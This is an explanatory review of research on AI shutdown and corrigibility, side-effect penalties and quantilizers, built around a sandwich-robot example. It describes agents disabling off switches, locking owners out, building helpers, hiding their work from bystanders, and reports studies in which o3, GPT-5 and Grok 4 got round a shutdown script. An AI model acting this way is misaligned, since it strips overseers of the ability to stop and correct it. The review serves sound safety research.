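If the robot is 99.99 per cent confident instead of 60 per cent, leaving her in control gains it only a thousandth of a point. If she presses the switch by mistake even one time in a hundred, the robot does better by disabling it. This does no harm if the robot's confidence is correct. But if it is confident because its programmers made an error in how it learns, it disables the switch exactly when she needs it. Taylor and colleagues conclude that uncertainty counteracts instrumental incentives without eliminating them, and that the incentives return as soon as the system is "confidently wrong". *Corrigibility Transformation*, discussed below, raises a related objection that the off-switch result requires an agent that is already trying to do what a person wants, and building such an agent is an unsolved problem.

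The obvious design for a system that knows it is flawed does not remove the motive to resist shutdown. In this design, the system lists the ways its objective might be wrong, gives each a probability, and chooses the plan that does best on average across the list. Taylor and colleagues reject it because the list may be flawed too. For example, a sandwich-making robot's list might cover errors about bread and fillings but not allergies. If its owner reaches for the off switch because of an allergy, nothing on the list explains her action, and the robot may treat it as a mistake. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that would stop even when it had no idea what it had got wrong, but they said it was not at all clear how to make this kind of reasoning more concrete.

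### How strong is the motive?

Later researchers have studied how widely incentives to resist shutdown arise and how to remove them. Some of the best-known results address only the first question, so the three conditions do not apply to those results. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved that in certain simplified environments, most possible reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and an agent that has been switched off has no options left. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the approach in 2023 to agents that learn their goals in training.

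Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains Krakovna and Kramar's argument. In their model, training fixes how an agent scores the situations it has met but leaves everything else open, and they treat all the reward functions that fit the training as equally likely. The agent then faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. If it cares enough about the distant future, any reward function that favours shutting down can be turned into one that favours carrying on by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state that the agent can keep returning to. The more such states there are, the smaller the share of functions that favour shutdown.

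Thorstad objects to the assumption of equal likelihood. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. Likewise, an agent trained to honour shutdown requests may honour a new kind of request. This seems right about current systems, which do generalize, though not necessarily in the way their makers intended. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he makes a similar objection to Turner and colleagues, arguing that a fact about most variations of an agent's values is weak evidence of how that agent will behave.

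Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorems do not rely on counting reward functions. They concern an agent that can prevent a press of the shutdown button, cause one or leave the button alone. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares about the results of tampering but not about tampering itself. Such an agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers what it expects without one, and causes the press if it prefers what it expects with one. The sandwich robot's 9.5 and 11.5 points are examples. Any design that meets the first of the three conditions must therefore break one of Thornley's assumptions or leave the agent with no preference between what it expects with a press and without one.

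Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the information an agent gets from a request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when asked. An agent that cares about people's wishes would likewise treat an urgent request as evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, and might then prefer to be off. He says researchers who think shutdown is difficult need to argue that future systems won't care enough about people's wishes to respond this way. But his reply depends on the agent having learned roughly the right values, and Taylor and colleagues wanted protection in case it hasn't. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since Thorstad is asking whether catastrophe is likely and the 2016 paper is about what would still work after a serious mistake.

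Since 2016, researchers have begun to test whether AI models resist shutdown. In a 2026 study that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the script in 88 to 95 per cent of cases. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team then found that telling three leading models how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. Much of it may thus have come from models putting the assigned task ahead of an unclear request. *ShutdownMod* (2026) notes that fixed test scenarios can leak into the data on which developers train later models,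 and instead inserts shutdown requests into recordings of other tasks. Even if models never resisted in such tests, this would fall short of Taylor and colleagues' aim, since a model that obeys a clear instruction may still have something to gain from disobeying it.

### Designs since 2016

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied safe interruptibility in systems that learn from rewards while people repeatedly interrupt them. A robot whose owner stops it every time it enters the pantry may learn to avoid the pantry, or to avoid the owner. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning methods can reach the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only particular algorithms, and only in the limit of long training. It also describes building an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

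In 2021, Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues defined these incentives precisely, using diagrams of cause and effect. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over something, such as a shutdown instruction, if influencing it is a means to a higher score. Methods based on indifference remove this incentive over the instruction, but they do not make the agent maintain equipment that matters only during a shutdown, or make sure that the instruction it gets is the right one. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), Carey and Everitt's 2023 requirements are that a system shut down on request, keep a human informed enough to make the request when it would help, and ensure that the shutdown does no harm. The 2016 conditions do not require keeping a human informed, so a robot could meet all three 2016 conditions and still let its owner go on believing that nothing was wrong.

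In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson take the opposite approach to indifference and propose agents whose goal is to be shut down. If such an agent escaped human control and could reach its off switch, it would shut itself down instead of causing damage. Like the robot with the 12-point reward, it would also have a reason to manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson accept this objection from 2015 but argue that the problem is not so serious. That may be true of an agent that can reach the switch, but the 2015 objection concerned one that cannot.

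Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), drops the assumption that an agent has a preference between every pair of outcomes. It would train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The robot would prefer a ten-minute run that ends with a sandwich to one that doesn't, but it would have no preference between running for ten minutes and running for two. Together with some further conditions, this implies that the agent maximizes its expected score while ignoring how likely each length is. By disabling the button, the robot would lose 0.5 points in a long run and gain nothing in a short one, so it does not disable it.

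Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 on small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game longer. They rewarded agents for choosing unpredictably between game lengths and for collecting as many coins as possible within whichever length resulted. The trained agents did nearly as well as possible at both. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a forum post on this work, extends it to language models.

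Thorstad objects that such agents give up too much. If pressing the button extends a game from two steps to five and lets the agent collect more coins, the agent still presses it only about half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. He compares this to a man deciding not to pay his taxes because he would rather have kept the money whether or not he goes to jail. Cullen and colleagues know about the problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* raises another problem, which is that an agent that ignores how likely each length is may treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. For example, a robot might receive a stop signal that fails one time in a million and plan carefully for that failure.

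*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also lets agents have incomplete preferences, and adds a rule that gives some goals strict priority over others. Without such a rule, a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty for disobeying a shutdown command. If the penalty is 1,000 points, for example, a task worth 20,000 can justify disobeying. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, describes the result as forcing designers to rank the stop command above every other objective. This ranking prevents disobedience, but an agent that gave the same priority to preserving its shutdown switch would keep checking the switch forever.

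*Corrigibility Transformation* makes the boldest claim, offering a way to convert any goal into one that accepts updates. According to the paper, the converted goals meet four of the five conditions that Soares and colleagues set in 2015, and an extension deals with the fifth, which concerns new agents.

The judgments in this table apply the 2016 conditions to each design. Those in the last row rely on the paper's own claims, and the rest are inferences from how the designs work.

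| Design | No incentive to cause or prevent a switch | Incentive to preserve the switch | Reasonable beliefs about the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Partly: the agent gains by tying presses to bad luck | No | No: it acts as if no press will come |
| Safe interruptibility | For some algorithms, after long training | No | No: it learns to act as if no interruption will come |
| Uncertainty about the goal | Only while the uncertainty lasts | Only while the uncertainty lasts | Yes |
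| Seeking shutdown | No: it seeks a press by design | Yes, for shutdown | Yes |
| Preferences only between runs of equal length | Yes, if training succeeds | No | In part: its predictions can be accurate, but its choices ignore the chance of a press |
| Corrigibility transformation | Yes, as claimed | In part, through the extension to new agents | Not settled by the claim |

Utility indifference, safe interruptibility and preferences only between runs of equal length leave the agent with no reason to keep its switch working, because an agent that is indifferent to whether the switch is pressed is also indifferent to whether pressing it would work. The sandwich robot built a disobedient helper for the same reason. People can partly make up for this by inspecting the switch themselves. An indifferent agent would not use resources to hide a broken switch from them, but it would not use resources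 to report one either.

Several of the later designs are also narrower than what Taylor and colleagues asked for, which was a switch from one objective function to another. Thornley's agents have no preference about when they stop, but they might still resist having their goals changed while they keep running. An owner could switch her robot off, rewrite its objective and start it again, but this works less well if the robot has built helpers that are still running.

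## Limiting side effects

An impact measure leaves the sandwich robot's motive to lock its owner out in place, but charges the robot for acting on it.

Taylor and colleagues introduced the topic with a different example, in which operators ask a system to build a house for a homeless family. The operators want it to understand, without being told, that it must not tear down nearby houses for materials. They could write a penalty for tearing down houses, but they would have to do the same for every other harm, including those they had not thought of. Taylor and colleagues instead wanted a general penalty on unnecessary side effects. It would have to exempt intended effects, since a system that avoided all large effects could not build the house.

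### Comparing the world with and without the system

The main proposal at the time came from Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, which Taylor and colleagues knew from a 2015 draft. It works in five steps:

1. The designers choose a baseline, meaning what would happen if the system did nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the system on.
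2. The designers choose a set of variables, *V*, that summarizes the state of the world.
3. For each plan, the system predicts how likely the various values of *V* are if it carries out the plan, and how likely they are under the baseline.
4. The distance between these two probability distributions is the plan's impact, *R*.
5. The system picks the plan with the highest *U* = *u* − *μR*, where *u* is its score on the task and *μ* sets how heavily impact counts.

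Armstrong and Levinstein suggested using millions or even billions of variables with little in common, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Nobody would need to measure them precisely. A system that took over the world would disturb some of them, and each extra variable makes it harder for the system to avoid disturbing any.

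The comparison uses probabilities because small acts can have large consequences by accident. In one example, a system makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and then decides a very close election. The system could not have predicted this, so its forecast of *V* hardly changes and the breakfast counts as low impact.

There are several ways to measure the distance. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the largest difference in probability for any one combination of values. Taylor and colleagues mention the earth mover's distance, which treats each distribution as a heap of earth and measures the work needed to turn one heap into the other. Suppose *V* contains only the number of sound houses in the street, which will be 10 if the system does nothing. Buying timber and building a house makes it 11, and tearing down five houses to build one makes it 6. If the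 system is certain of these forecasts, the largest difference in probability is 1 for both plans, because each lowers the probability of 10 houses from 1 to 0. The earth mover's distance is 1 for the timber plan and 4 for the demolition plan.

The task score *u* should have an upper limit that the system can easily approach. Otherwise the system could offset any impact by doing more of the task, for example by building a million houses.

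### The house that nobody may enter

Taylor and colleagues thought the main problem with this scheme was that it cannot separate intended effects from unintended ones. If a system builds a house, somebody may live there for years, and the effects on their career and the local economy all count as impact. Suppose that the system earns 1 point for a finished house, loses 0.1 for the impact of building it, and loses another 0.3 for the effects of a family living there. If the family moves in, the system scores 0.6. If it keeps them out, which loses it a further 0.05 instead of the 0.3, it scores 0.85. Without the impact penalty, it would have no reason to keep them out. The problem gets worse with larger tasks. A cure for cancer would change millions of lives, so a system that found one would have a reason to keep it from patients.

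Armstrong and Levinstein knew that a low-impact system might be useless, and proposed ways to exempt the effects that people want. In one, the operators ask for a stock tip and promise to announce that the advice was good if their fortune grows tenfold within a year. The system then measures its impact by comparing only worlds in which they make the announcement, so their wealth no longer counts as an impact but its other effects still do. For this to be safe, the announcement must have a reasonable chance of happening without the system, as it would if the operators otherwise picked at random from a limited list of stocks. The method is less suited to providing a homeless family with a new house, because that rarely happens by luck.

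Taylor and colleagues suggested that the system use computer scientist Judea Pearl's formal theory of cause and effect to work out which effects follow from achieving the goal itself. The family's new life follows from the house existing, so it would not count as a side effect. Tearing down nearby houses is something the system does on the way to the goal, so it would count, and presumably so would locking the family out.

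This distinction does not quite match what people intend. If the design is unsound and the house eventually collapses, the collapse follows from the goal although nobody wanted it. Operators also accept some effects that do not follow from the goal, such as spending money on materials. Taylor and colleagues therefore also wanted the system to ask its operator about possible effects. They suggested both ideas as research directions but did not develop either.

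### A small penalty against a small gain

In the sandwich example from the talk that MIRI published, the robot raises its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.9999 per cent by keeping people from stepping in. If a sandwich is worth 1 point, the robot's expected gain is 0.000999 points. The robot leaves people alone if the penalty for interfering, *μ* times the extra impact, is larger than this gain. Because the gain is so small, even a weak penalty could be enough.

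However, the measure has to detect the interference. If *V* contains only variables that a locked kitchen door does not affect, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the extra impact of locking the door is zero, and no value of *μ* will help. Armstrong and Levinstein chose their variables to detect a system that was gaining great power, but a robot can avoid its off switch without that much power, perhaps just by telling its owner that everything is fine.

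The robot's gain from locking the door also depends on how likely its owner is to switch it off. Suppose the penalty for locking the door is 0.002 points, about twice the gain in Taylor's example. If the owner has seen the robot pick up a toxic ingredient and is 90 per cent likely to switch it off, locking her out gains the robot about 0.9 points, far more than the penalty. Unlike utility indifference, a fixed penalty leaves the probability of a press in the robot's calculation, so the robot gains most from interfering when its owner is most likely to stop it.

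A larger *μ* would increase the penalty for interference, but also the penalty for doing the task. Armstrong and Levinstein describe starting with *μ* so large that the system does nothing, then lowering it until the system does something useful. They warn that a million small reductions might have no effect and the next might lead to dangerous behaviour. If every useful action has large consequences, there may be no setting that is both safe and useful.

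A system could also lower its penalty by hiding what it does. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures is based on how much evidence a future observer would need to tell whether the system had ever been on, so leaving no trace would count as very low impact. The observer is assumed to have unlimited computing power and access to all the evidence, so fooling bystanders should not lower the score much. But the system itself has to estimate what this observer would find, and a simpler measure based on what people notice would reward deception directly. Taylor and colleagues imagined a system with an impact penalty that uses all its resources to keep bystanders from noticing its work, as discreetly as possible. This could be worse for shutdown than no penalty, because operators are unlikely to stop a system if they don't know what it is doing. Taylor and colleagues gave the example under mild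 optimization, since a system that searched less hard might never find such a plan.

The baseline can make shutdown count as an impact. If the owner switches the robot off because it did something alarming, she may complain to the manufacturer, which may recall the model. None of this would happen if nobody had ever switched the robot on. Suppose that the aftermath would add 5 points to the robot's impact penalty and that a press of the switch is 10 per cent likely. Leaving the door unlocked then has an expected penalty of 0.5. If locking it adds only 0.01, the robot locks it to reduce its impact, even if it gains nothing on the task. Armstrong and Levinstein recognized the related difficulty that people might report and discuss the mere fact that a system had acted, which might affect economic policy and the future of AI.

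### Measuring what an agent can still do

Later researchers looked less at facts about the world and more at what an agent could still do in it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated the choice of baseline from the choice of how to measure deviation from it. They worked at the AI company DeepMind. Their measure, relative reachability, asks how many states of the world the agent has made harder to reach:

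penalty = average over all states *x* of max(reach(*b*, *x*) − reach(*s*, *x*), 0).

Here *s* is the current state and *b* is the baseline state. The quantity reach(*s*, *x*) is 1 if the agent is already in state *x*, decreases with the number of steps needed to reach *x*, and is 0 if the agent can no longer get there.

Suppose a robot has to move a box out of its way. If it pushes the box into a corner, it cannot get the box out, and 40 of 100 possible states become unreachable. Pushing the box sideways makes 10 unreachable. If we ignore the number of steps, the penalties are 0.4 and 0.1, so the robot prefers to push the box sideways. A simpler rule that penalizes the robot only for being unable to return to the baseline state would give both pushes the maximum penalty, and would penalize breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred.

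Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, considered the ability to pursue goals instead of the ability to reach states. They started from a problem of correction. Designers can rewrite a faulty reward function, but if a robot has already broken the factory's equipment, the new function comes too late. Since the designers don't yet know what the right function is, Turner and colleagues made the agent preserve its ability to pursue other, randomly generated goals. They called this attainable utility preservation. The agent's reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is

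*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅),

where *R* is the reward for the task, ∅ means doing nothing, and *Q*ᵢ is the most the agent could expect to score on auxiliary goal *i* from then on. The number *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that there are two auxiliary goals, on which the agent could score 10 and 20 if it did nothing and 7 and 26 if it took the action. The changes are 3 and 6, which add up to 9 out of 30, or 0.3. With *λ* at 0.67, the penalty is about 0.2.

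The review *Low impact agency* (2023) places relative reachability and attainable utility preservation in one family of formulas, which compare what an agent can achieve now with what it could achieve under a baseline. Relative reachability penalizes only losses of ability, while attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains, a difference that matters for shutdown.

### An agent that can disable its off switch

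Turner and colleagues tested their method in gridworlds, small grids on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, called Correction, the agent gets 1 point for reaching a goal square, but the episode ends unless it disables an off switch within its first two steps. It cannot reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the designers want it to fail at the task.

Another gridworld tests for offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own work to reduce the penalty. A vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break at the end, and the agent gets a point for rescuing it. If the penalty measures deviation from a world in which the agent never acted, an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it exists, because the vase would have broken in that world. The agent can therefore do better by collecting the point and then putting the vase back on the belt. Similarly, the system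 in the house example finishes the house and then cancels its effects.

| Agent | Lets itself be shut down | Leaves the rescued vase safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner without a penalty | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | No | No |
| Attainable utility preservation, full version | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but counting only losses of ability | No | Yes |
| The same, but with the starting state as baseline | No | Yes |
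| The same, but with "never acted" as baseline | Yes | No |
| The same, but looking only one step ahead | No | Yes |

An agent that is off cannot pursue any goal, so disabling its off switch increases its abilities compared with being shut down. Penalties that count only losses of ability don't include this increase. The full version also counts gains, so it counts disabling the switch as a large change in the agent's ability to pursue almost every goal.

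The agent also has to look far enough ahead. If it waits for one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so waiting seems almost as good as disabling it at once. In an example with a single auxiliary goal of staying on, Turner and colleagues showed that the one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1. With the settings from their experiments, a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. The full version avoids this underestimate by predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing for several steps.

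Krakovna and colleagues ran a version of the same test and got similar results with the "never acted" baseline. Agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for all changes did not. With the starting state as baseline, however, all their agents left the switch alone, while Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. The strength of the penalty may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues report that their agent would have left the switch alone with *λ* above 1. Krakovna and colleagues tried many penalty strengths and kept the best. They also note that their results on the switch do not carry over to another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode does not end. How well a penalty protects the off switch therefore depends partly on how the designers model being off.

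Attainable utility preservation works better for the sandwich robot than a fixed penalty for locking the door. Suppose the robot can score 10 points on each auxiliary goal if it stays on and none if it is off, and making the sandwich carries no penalty. If its owner is 90 per cent likely to switch it off, it can expect 1 point on each goal if it does nothing and 10 if it locks her out. With *λ* at 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the penalty for locking her out is 0.67 × 9, or about 6 points. The robot would gain only 0.9 points by doing so, so it leaves the door open.

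In Taylor's original case, where an interruption is unlikely, the same robot fails. Locking the door raises its expected score on each goal by a tenth of a per cent, from 9.99 to 9.99999. The gain of 0.000999 exceeds the penalty of about 0.00067, so the robot locks the door. It would give way to an owner who was already reaching for the switch, but would lock her out earlier in the day, when she was unlikely to use it. A *λ* above 1 would prevent this. In the gridworlds, however, no agent with a *λ* above 1 reached the goal, because doing so ended the episode and with it the agent's ability to pursue any other goal.

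### Helpers and winding roads

The full version of attainable utility preservation avoids offsetting by using a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. A rescued vase therefore counts once and then becomes part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of this, but pointed out a weakness. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but such a baseline is hard to define for every task.

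Helper agents are a more serious problem for shutdown. After building a helper, the robot can stand still and incur no further penalty, whatever the helper does, because its own action is the same as doing nothing. In the Alignment Forum post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong concludes that with this baseline a helper completely undermines every impact measure. The robot could build a helper that guards the robot's off switch, and it would be penalized only for building the helper.

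A penalty based on long-range predictions could count the helper's expected effects against the robot when the robot builds it. But the formula limits the robot's own abilities, while it limits only what the helper actually does. In Armstrong's example, the agent should not press a red button or acquire the power to teleport. The helper still can't press the button, but it can acquire the power to teleport. The 2016 conditions for switching objectives have the same gap.

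Armstrong and Levinstein had already noted that several low-impact systems might together have a large impact, and they proposed using this deliberately. In their example, one system would supply the horizontal aim for a laser meant to deflect an asteroid, and another would supply the vertical aim. Each would assume that the other was off, so that the laser would miss and its own output would have little impact. This works only if neither can discover that the other is running.

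### From gridworlds to language models

Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical outside small gridworlds. Attainable utility preservation is easier to scale. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested it in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent scores points by, for example, removing red cells. Some levels contain fragile green patterns that don't affect the score, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed these patterns.

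In the small gridworlds, Turner and colleagues had used up to 30 random auxiliary goals. Here they used one, which a small neural network produced from the agent's random exploration. They compared the penalized agent with one trained by the same method without a penalty. On an easy building task, the penalized agent caused 28 per cent as many side effects as the unpenalized agent and slightly outperformed it. On a harder version, it caused 63 per cent as many but scored lower. On a task of removing cells, it caused about three quarters as many for a similar score. On the fourth task, where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39 per cent as many and scored 11 per cent higher.

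Most of these reductions are large, but the penalized agent still did a good deal of damage, and Turner and colleagues tested it on the same levels it had trained on. A cruder penalty on any change from the starting position prevented more damage on two of the tasks but also lowered the score. When they made their own penalty much stronger, the agent stopped moving. None of the tasks had an off switch, so the experiment does not show whether the gridworld result on shutdown scales up. The researchers advised developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

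Explaining a grant for Turner's research in 2019, Oliver Habryka wrote that work on impact measures was very unlikely to lead to much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. He added that other researchers shared this view, though some people whose judgment he trusted were excited about the work. Turner reproduced the passage in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*. Other researchers gave up on a fully general measure. According to the review *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein had the agent learn a separate penalty for negative side effects and reduce those effects while staying close to the best way of doing the task.

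Research on general measures continues, usually as part of a larger method. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but adjusts the penalty's weight as the system runs, which may ease the problem of choosing *λ* in advance. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), the agent's objective has several terms, including one for caution about irreversible effects and another that protects access to the off switch.

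Side effects have become a practical concern with language-model agents, which use tools such as email and calendars on a person's behalf. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models on 201 office tasks and recorded actions that the user had not authorized, such as writing to the wrong recipient. Agents took such actions in 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs. Even when they achieved what the user had asked for, they made unauthorized changes 12.8 per cent of the time. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, at 38.8 per cent.

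The test's designers specified what the user had authorized for each task, and a program checked the record of the agent's actions against this rather than against a general measure of impact. That is possible for 201 office tasks, but Taylor and colleagues hoped to avoid this kind of task-by-task specification. The test's traps cover ambiguity, wrong targets, knock-on harm and going beyond the request, but not resistance to being stopped.

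## Limiting how hard a system optimizes

An impact penalty limits how much a system changes the world, but not how hard it works to score well under the penalty. Taylor and colleagues address that effort in their seventh topic, mild optimization. In one example, operators ask a system for 1,000 paper clips. Making them changes very little, but the system can always become slightly more certain that it has made 1,000 and that its sensors have not miscounted, so it spends every resource it has on making sure. The sandwich robot does the same on a smaller scale when it locks a door to raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.9999 per cent.

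Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that spends enough resources to achieve its goal pretty well, with pretty high probability, using plans that are clever enough but not as clever as possible. Many AI systems in 2016 already optimized mildly in this sense, but only because they lacked the resources and ability to optimize harder. The 2016 paper reviews several ways to keep a more capable system mild.

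### Penalties on effort and early stopping

Machine learning already had tools for limiting optimization, such as regularization, which penalizes extreme or complicated solutions to keep a learner from fitting accidents in its training data. In principle, designers could add a similar penalty for optimizing too hard, but nobody knew how to measure how hard a system optimizes. Some formal measures came close, such as Legg and Hutter's "universal intelligence", but Taylor and colleagues knew of no attempt to use one as a penalty. They also saw that such a penalty might simply make a system less intelligent, when they wanted one that would lead it to reach its goal quickly and waste little.

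Early stopping ends training before the learner has fitted its data as closely as it can, which often makes it work better on new cases. Game developers similarly limit how many moves ahead a chess program searches. They want the program to challenge players without overwhelming them, but that goal is hard to write as an objective, so they limit how well the program pursues the objective it has.

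A limit on the amount of search doesn't control what the search finds, though. A robot that considers only ten plans may still consider locking the door. If the limit works because the robot never thinks of the door, depending on it breaks the agenda's rule against relying on a system's inability to come up with a strategy. To compare methods, Taylor and colleagues suggested building environments like old Atari games, with glitches that only a particularly clever sequence of actions can exploit, and looking for systems that score well without using the glitches.

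### Good enough

Bostrom had suggested satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. A satisficing system has a threshold and may carry out any plan that passes it.

Taylor and colleagues imagine a clever system that must make at least 1,234,567 paper clips and accepts any plan with at least a 99.9 per cent chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paper clips as physically possible. That plan would probably meet the threshold, so the system would stop searching and carry it out. Bostrom acknowledged this flaw in using a threshold.

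The sandwich robot has the same problem. With a threshold of 99.9 per cent, it may simply make the sandwich or lock the door before making it, depending on the order in which it considers the two plans, since both pass. With a threshold of 99.95 per cent, only the plan with the locked door passes. A threshold excludes plans that are unlikely to work, so it does not address the owner's worry about plans that go too far to ensure success.

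### Quantilizers

Taylor's own proposal, which she published in 2015, is the quantilizer. It needs a trusted distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some source of behaviour that the designers consider reasonably safe. It could, for example, be the probability that a person would take that action. The designers also choose a fraction *q*, such as 1 per cent. The system then makes its choice in three steps:

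1. It ranks the possible actions by how well it expects them to score.
2. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until they make up a share *q* of the trusted distribution.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their trusted probabilities.

If *q* is 1, the system behaves just like the trusted distribution. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer.

Write *γ*(*a*) for the trusted probability of action *a*, and *P*(*a*) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The actions that the system keeps have a total trusted probability of *q*, so it has to divide each one's probability by *q* to make them add up to 1. It never takes any of the other actions. Therefore, for every action,

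*P*(*a*) ≤ *γ*(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *γ*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The expected harm is thus at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. MIRI explained when announcing the paper that choosing from the top 10 per cent does at most 10 times as much expected harm, and choosing from the top 1 per cent at most 100 times as much.

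The quantilizer's bound holds even if nobody knows *c*. It therefore covers harms that nobody has thought of, as well as those an impact measure can miss, such as a locked kitchen door.

Taylor also showed that no other rule with this guarantee scores better. If the bound has to hold for every possible pattern of harm, it has to hold when only one action *a* is harmful, which limits that action's probability to *γ*(*a*)/*q*. Any action might be the harmful one, so the limit applies to every action. The best a rule can then do is give the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

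### The off switch and the top 1 per cent

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 ordinary plans for making a sandwich disables the robot's off switch. If the robot chooses at random from the top 1 per cent of these plans, the chance that it disables the switch is at most 1 in 100. The chance would often be that high, because a plan that prevents interruptions is more likely to succeed and so ranks near the top.

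This limit holds however much the robot would gain, unlike the protection from a fixed impact penalty. If the owner is 90 per cent likely to switch the robot off, a quantilizer ranks the locked door highest but still chooses it no more than 1 time in 100. The limit also satisfies the rule that a safety method must not depend on the system's ignorance, since the robot can know all about the switch and what disabling it would achieve. But it does not meet the stricter standard of 2015, because the robot's objective still favours resisting shutdown.

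The trusted probability of interference may be higher than 1 in 10,000 when the owner reaches for the switch. If the trusted distribution describes what people do, it includes how they react when somebody interrupts their work, and people sometimes resist. The probability might then be 1 in 100, and a quantilizer that chose from the top 1 per cent could interfere every time.

### Repeated choices

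The bound covers only one choice. If the robot makes 100 sandwiches and chooses each plan independently, with a 1 in 100 chance of disabling the switch each time, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If it drew plans straight from the trusted distribution, the chance would be about 1 per cent. The first figure is still less than 100 times the second, so the quantilizer stays within its guarantee in relative terms. But if the owner can't repair the switch, the robot has to disable it only once to prevent any later shutdown by that switch.

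Some harms come only from a combination of choices, and their probability can also rise by more than the ratio. Suppose the robot can block the way to its switch by leaving a trolley in the hall on Monday and stacking boxes on it on Tuesday. In ordinary behaviour, each step happens 1 time in 100, so both happen 1 time in 10,000. A robot that plans ahead and chooses separately from the top 1 per cent each day might take both steps with certainty, making the blockage 10,000 times as likely. Taylor described an extreme case in which a program buys or sells one share every minute while another computer records its choices as 0s and 1s, and after a million minutes runs the record as software. The record could encode a dangerous AI even though each trade is ordinary.

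The robot could instead choose a plan for both days at once from the top 1 per cent of two-day plans, which would keep the chance of a blocked switch to at most 1 in 100. But this severely limits the quantilizer over long periods. To keep the factor at 100 over 100 days, the robot could multiply the probability of an action by only about 1.05 on an average day. This amounts to discarding the worst 4.5 per cent of plans and picking at random from the rest, which is barely better than sampling from the trusted distribution.

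*Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends quantilization to environments where an agent makes a sequence of choices. It gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimizing. But it assumes that harms are independent across choices, which does not hold for the trolley and the boxes.

### Where the trusted distribution comes from

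Taylor and colleagues considered the trusted distribution the main problem with quantilizers. A random action from it has to be safe, and a random action from its top 1 per cent has to be likely to solve the task. These requirements conflict for difficult tasks, because the limit that reduces the chance of disaster also reduces the chance of success.

Suppose that the distribution describes what medical researchers do, and that one ordinary plan in a million would cure a certain cancer. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 1 per cent finds the cure at most 1 time in 10,000. To succeed half the time, it would have to choose from the top two millionths, which could make a plan up to 500,000 times more likely. If 1 in 10,000 ordinary plans disables the off switch, the bound gives no protection. For the bound to keep that risk to 1 in 100, such plans could be no more common than 1 in 50 million.

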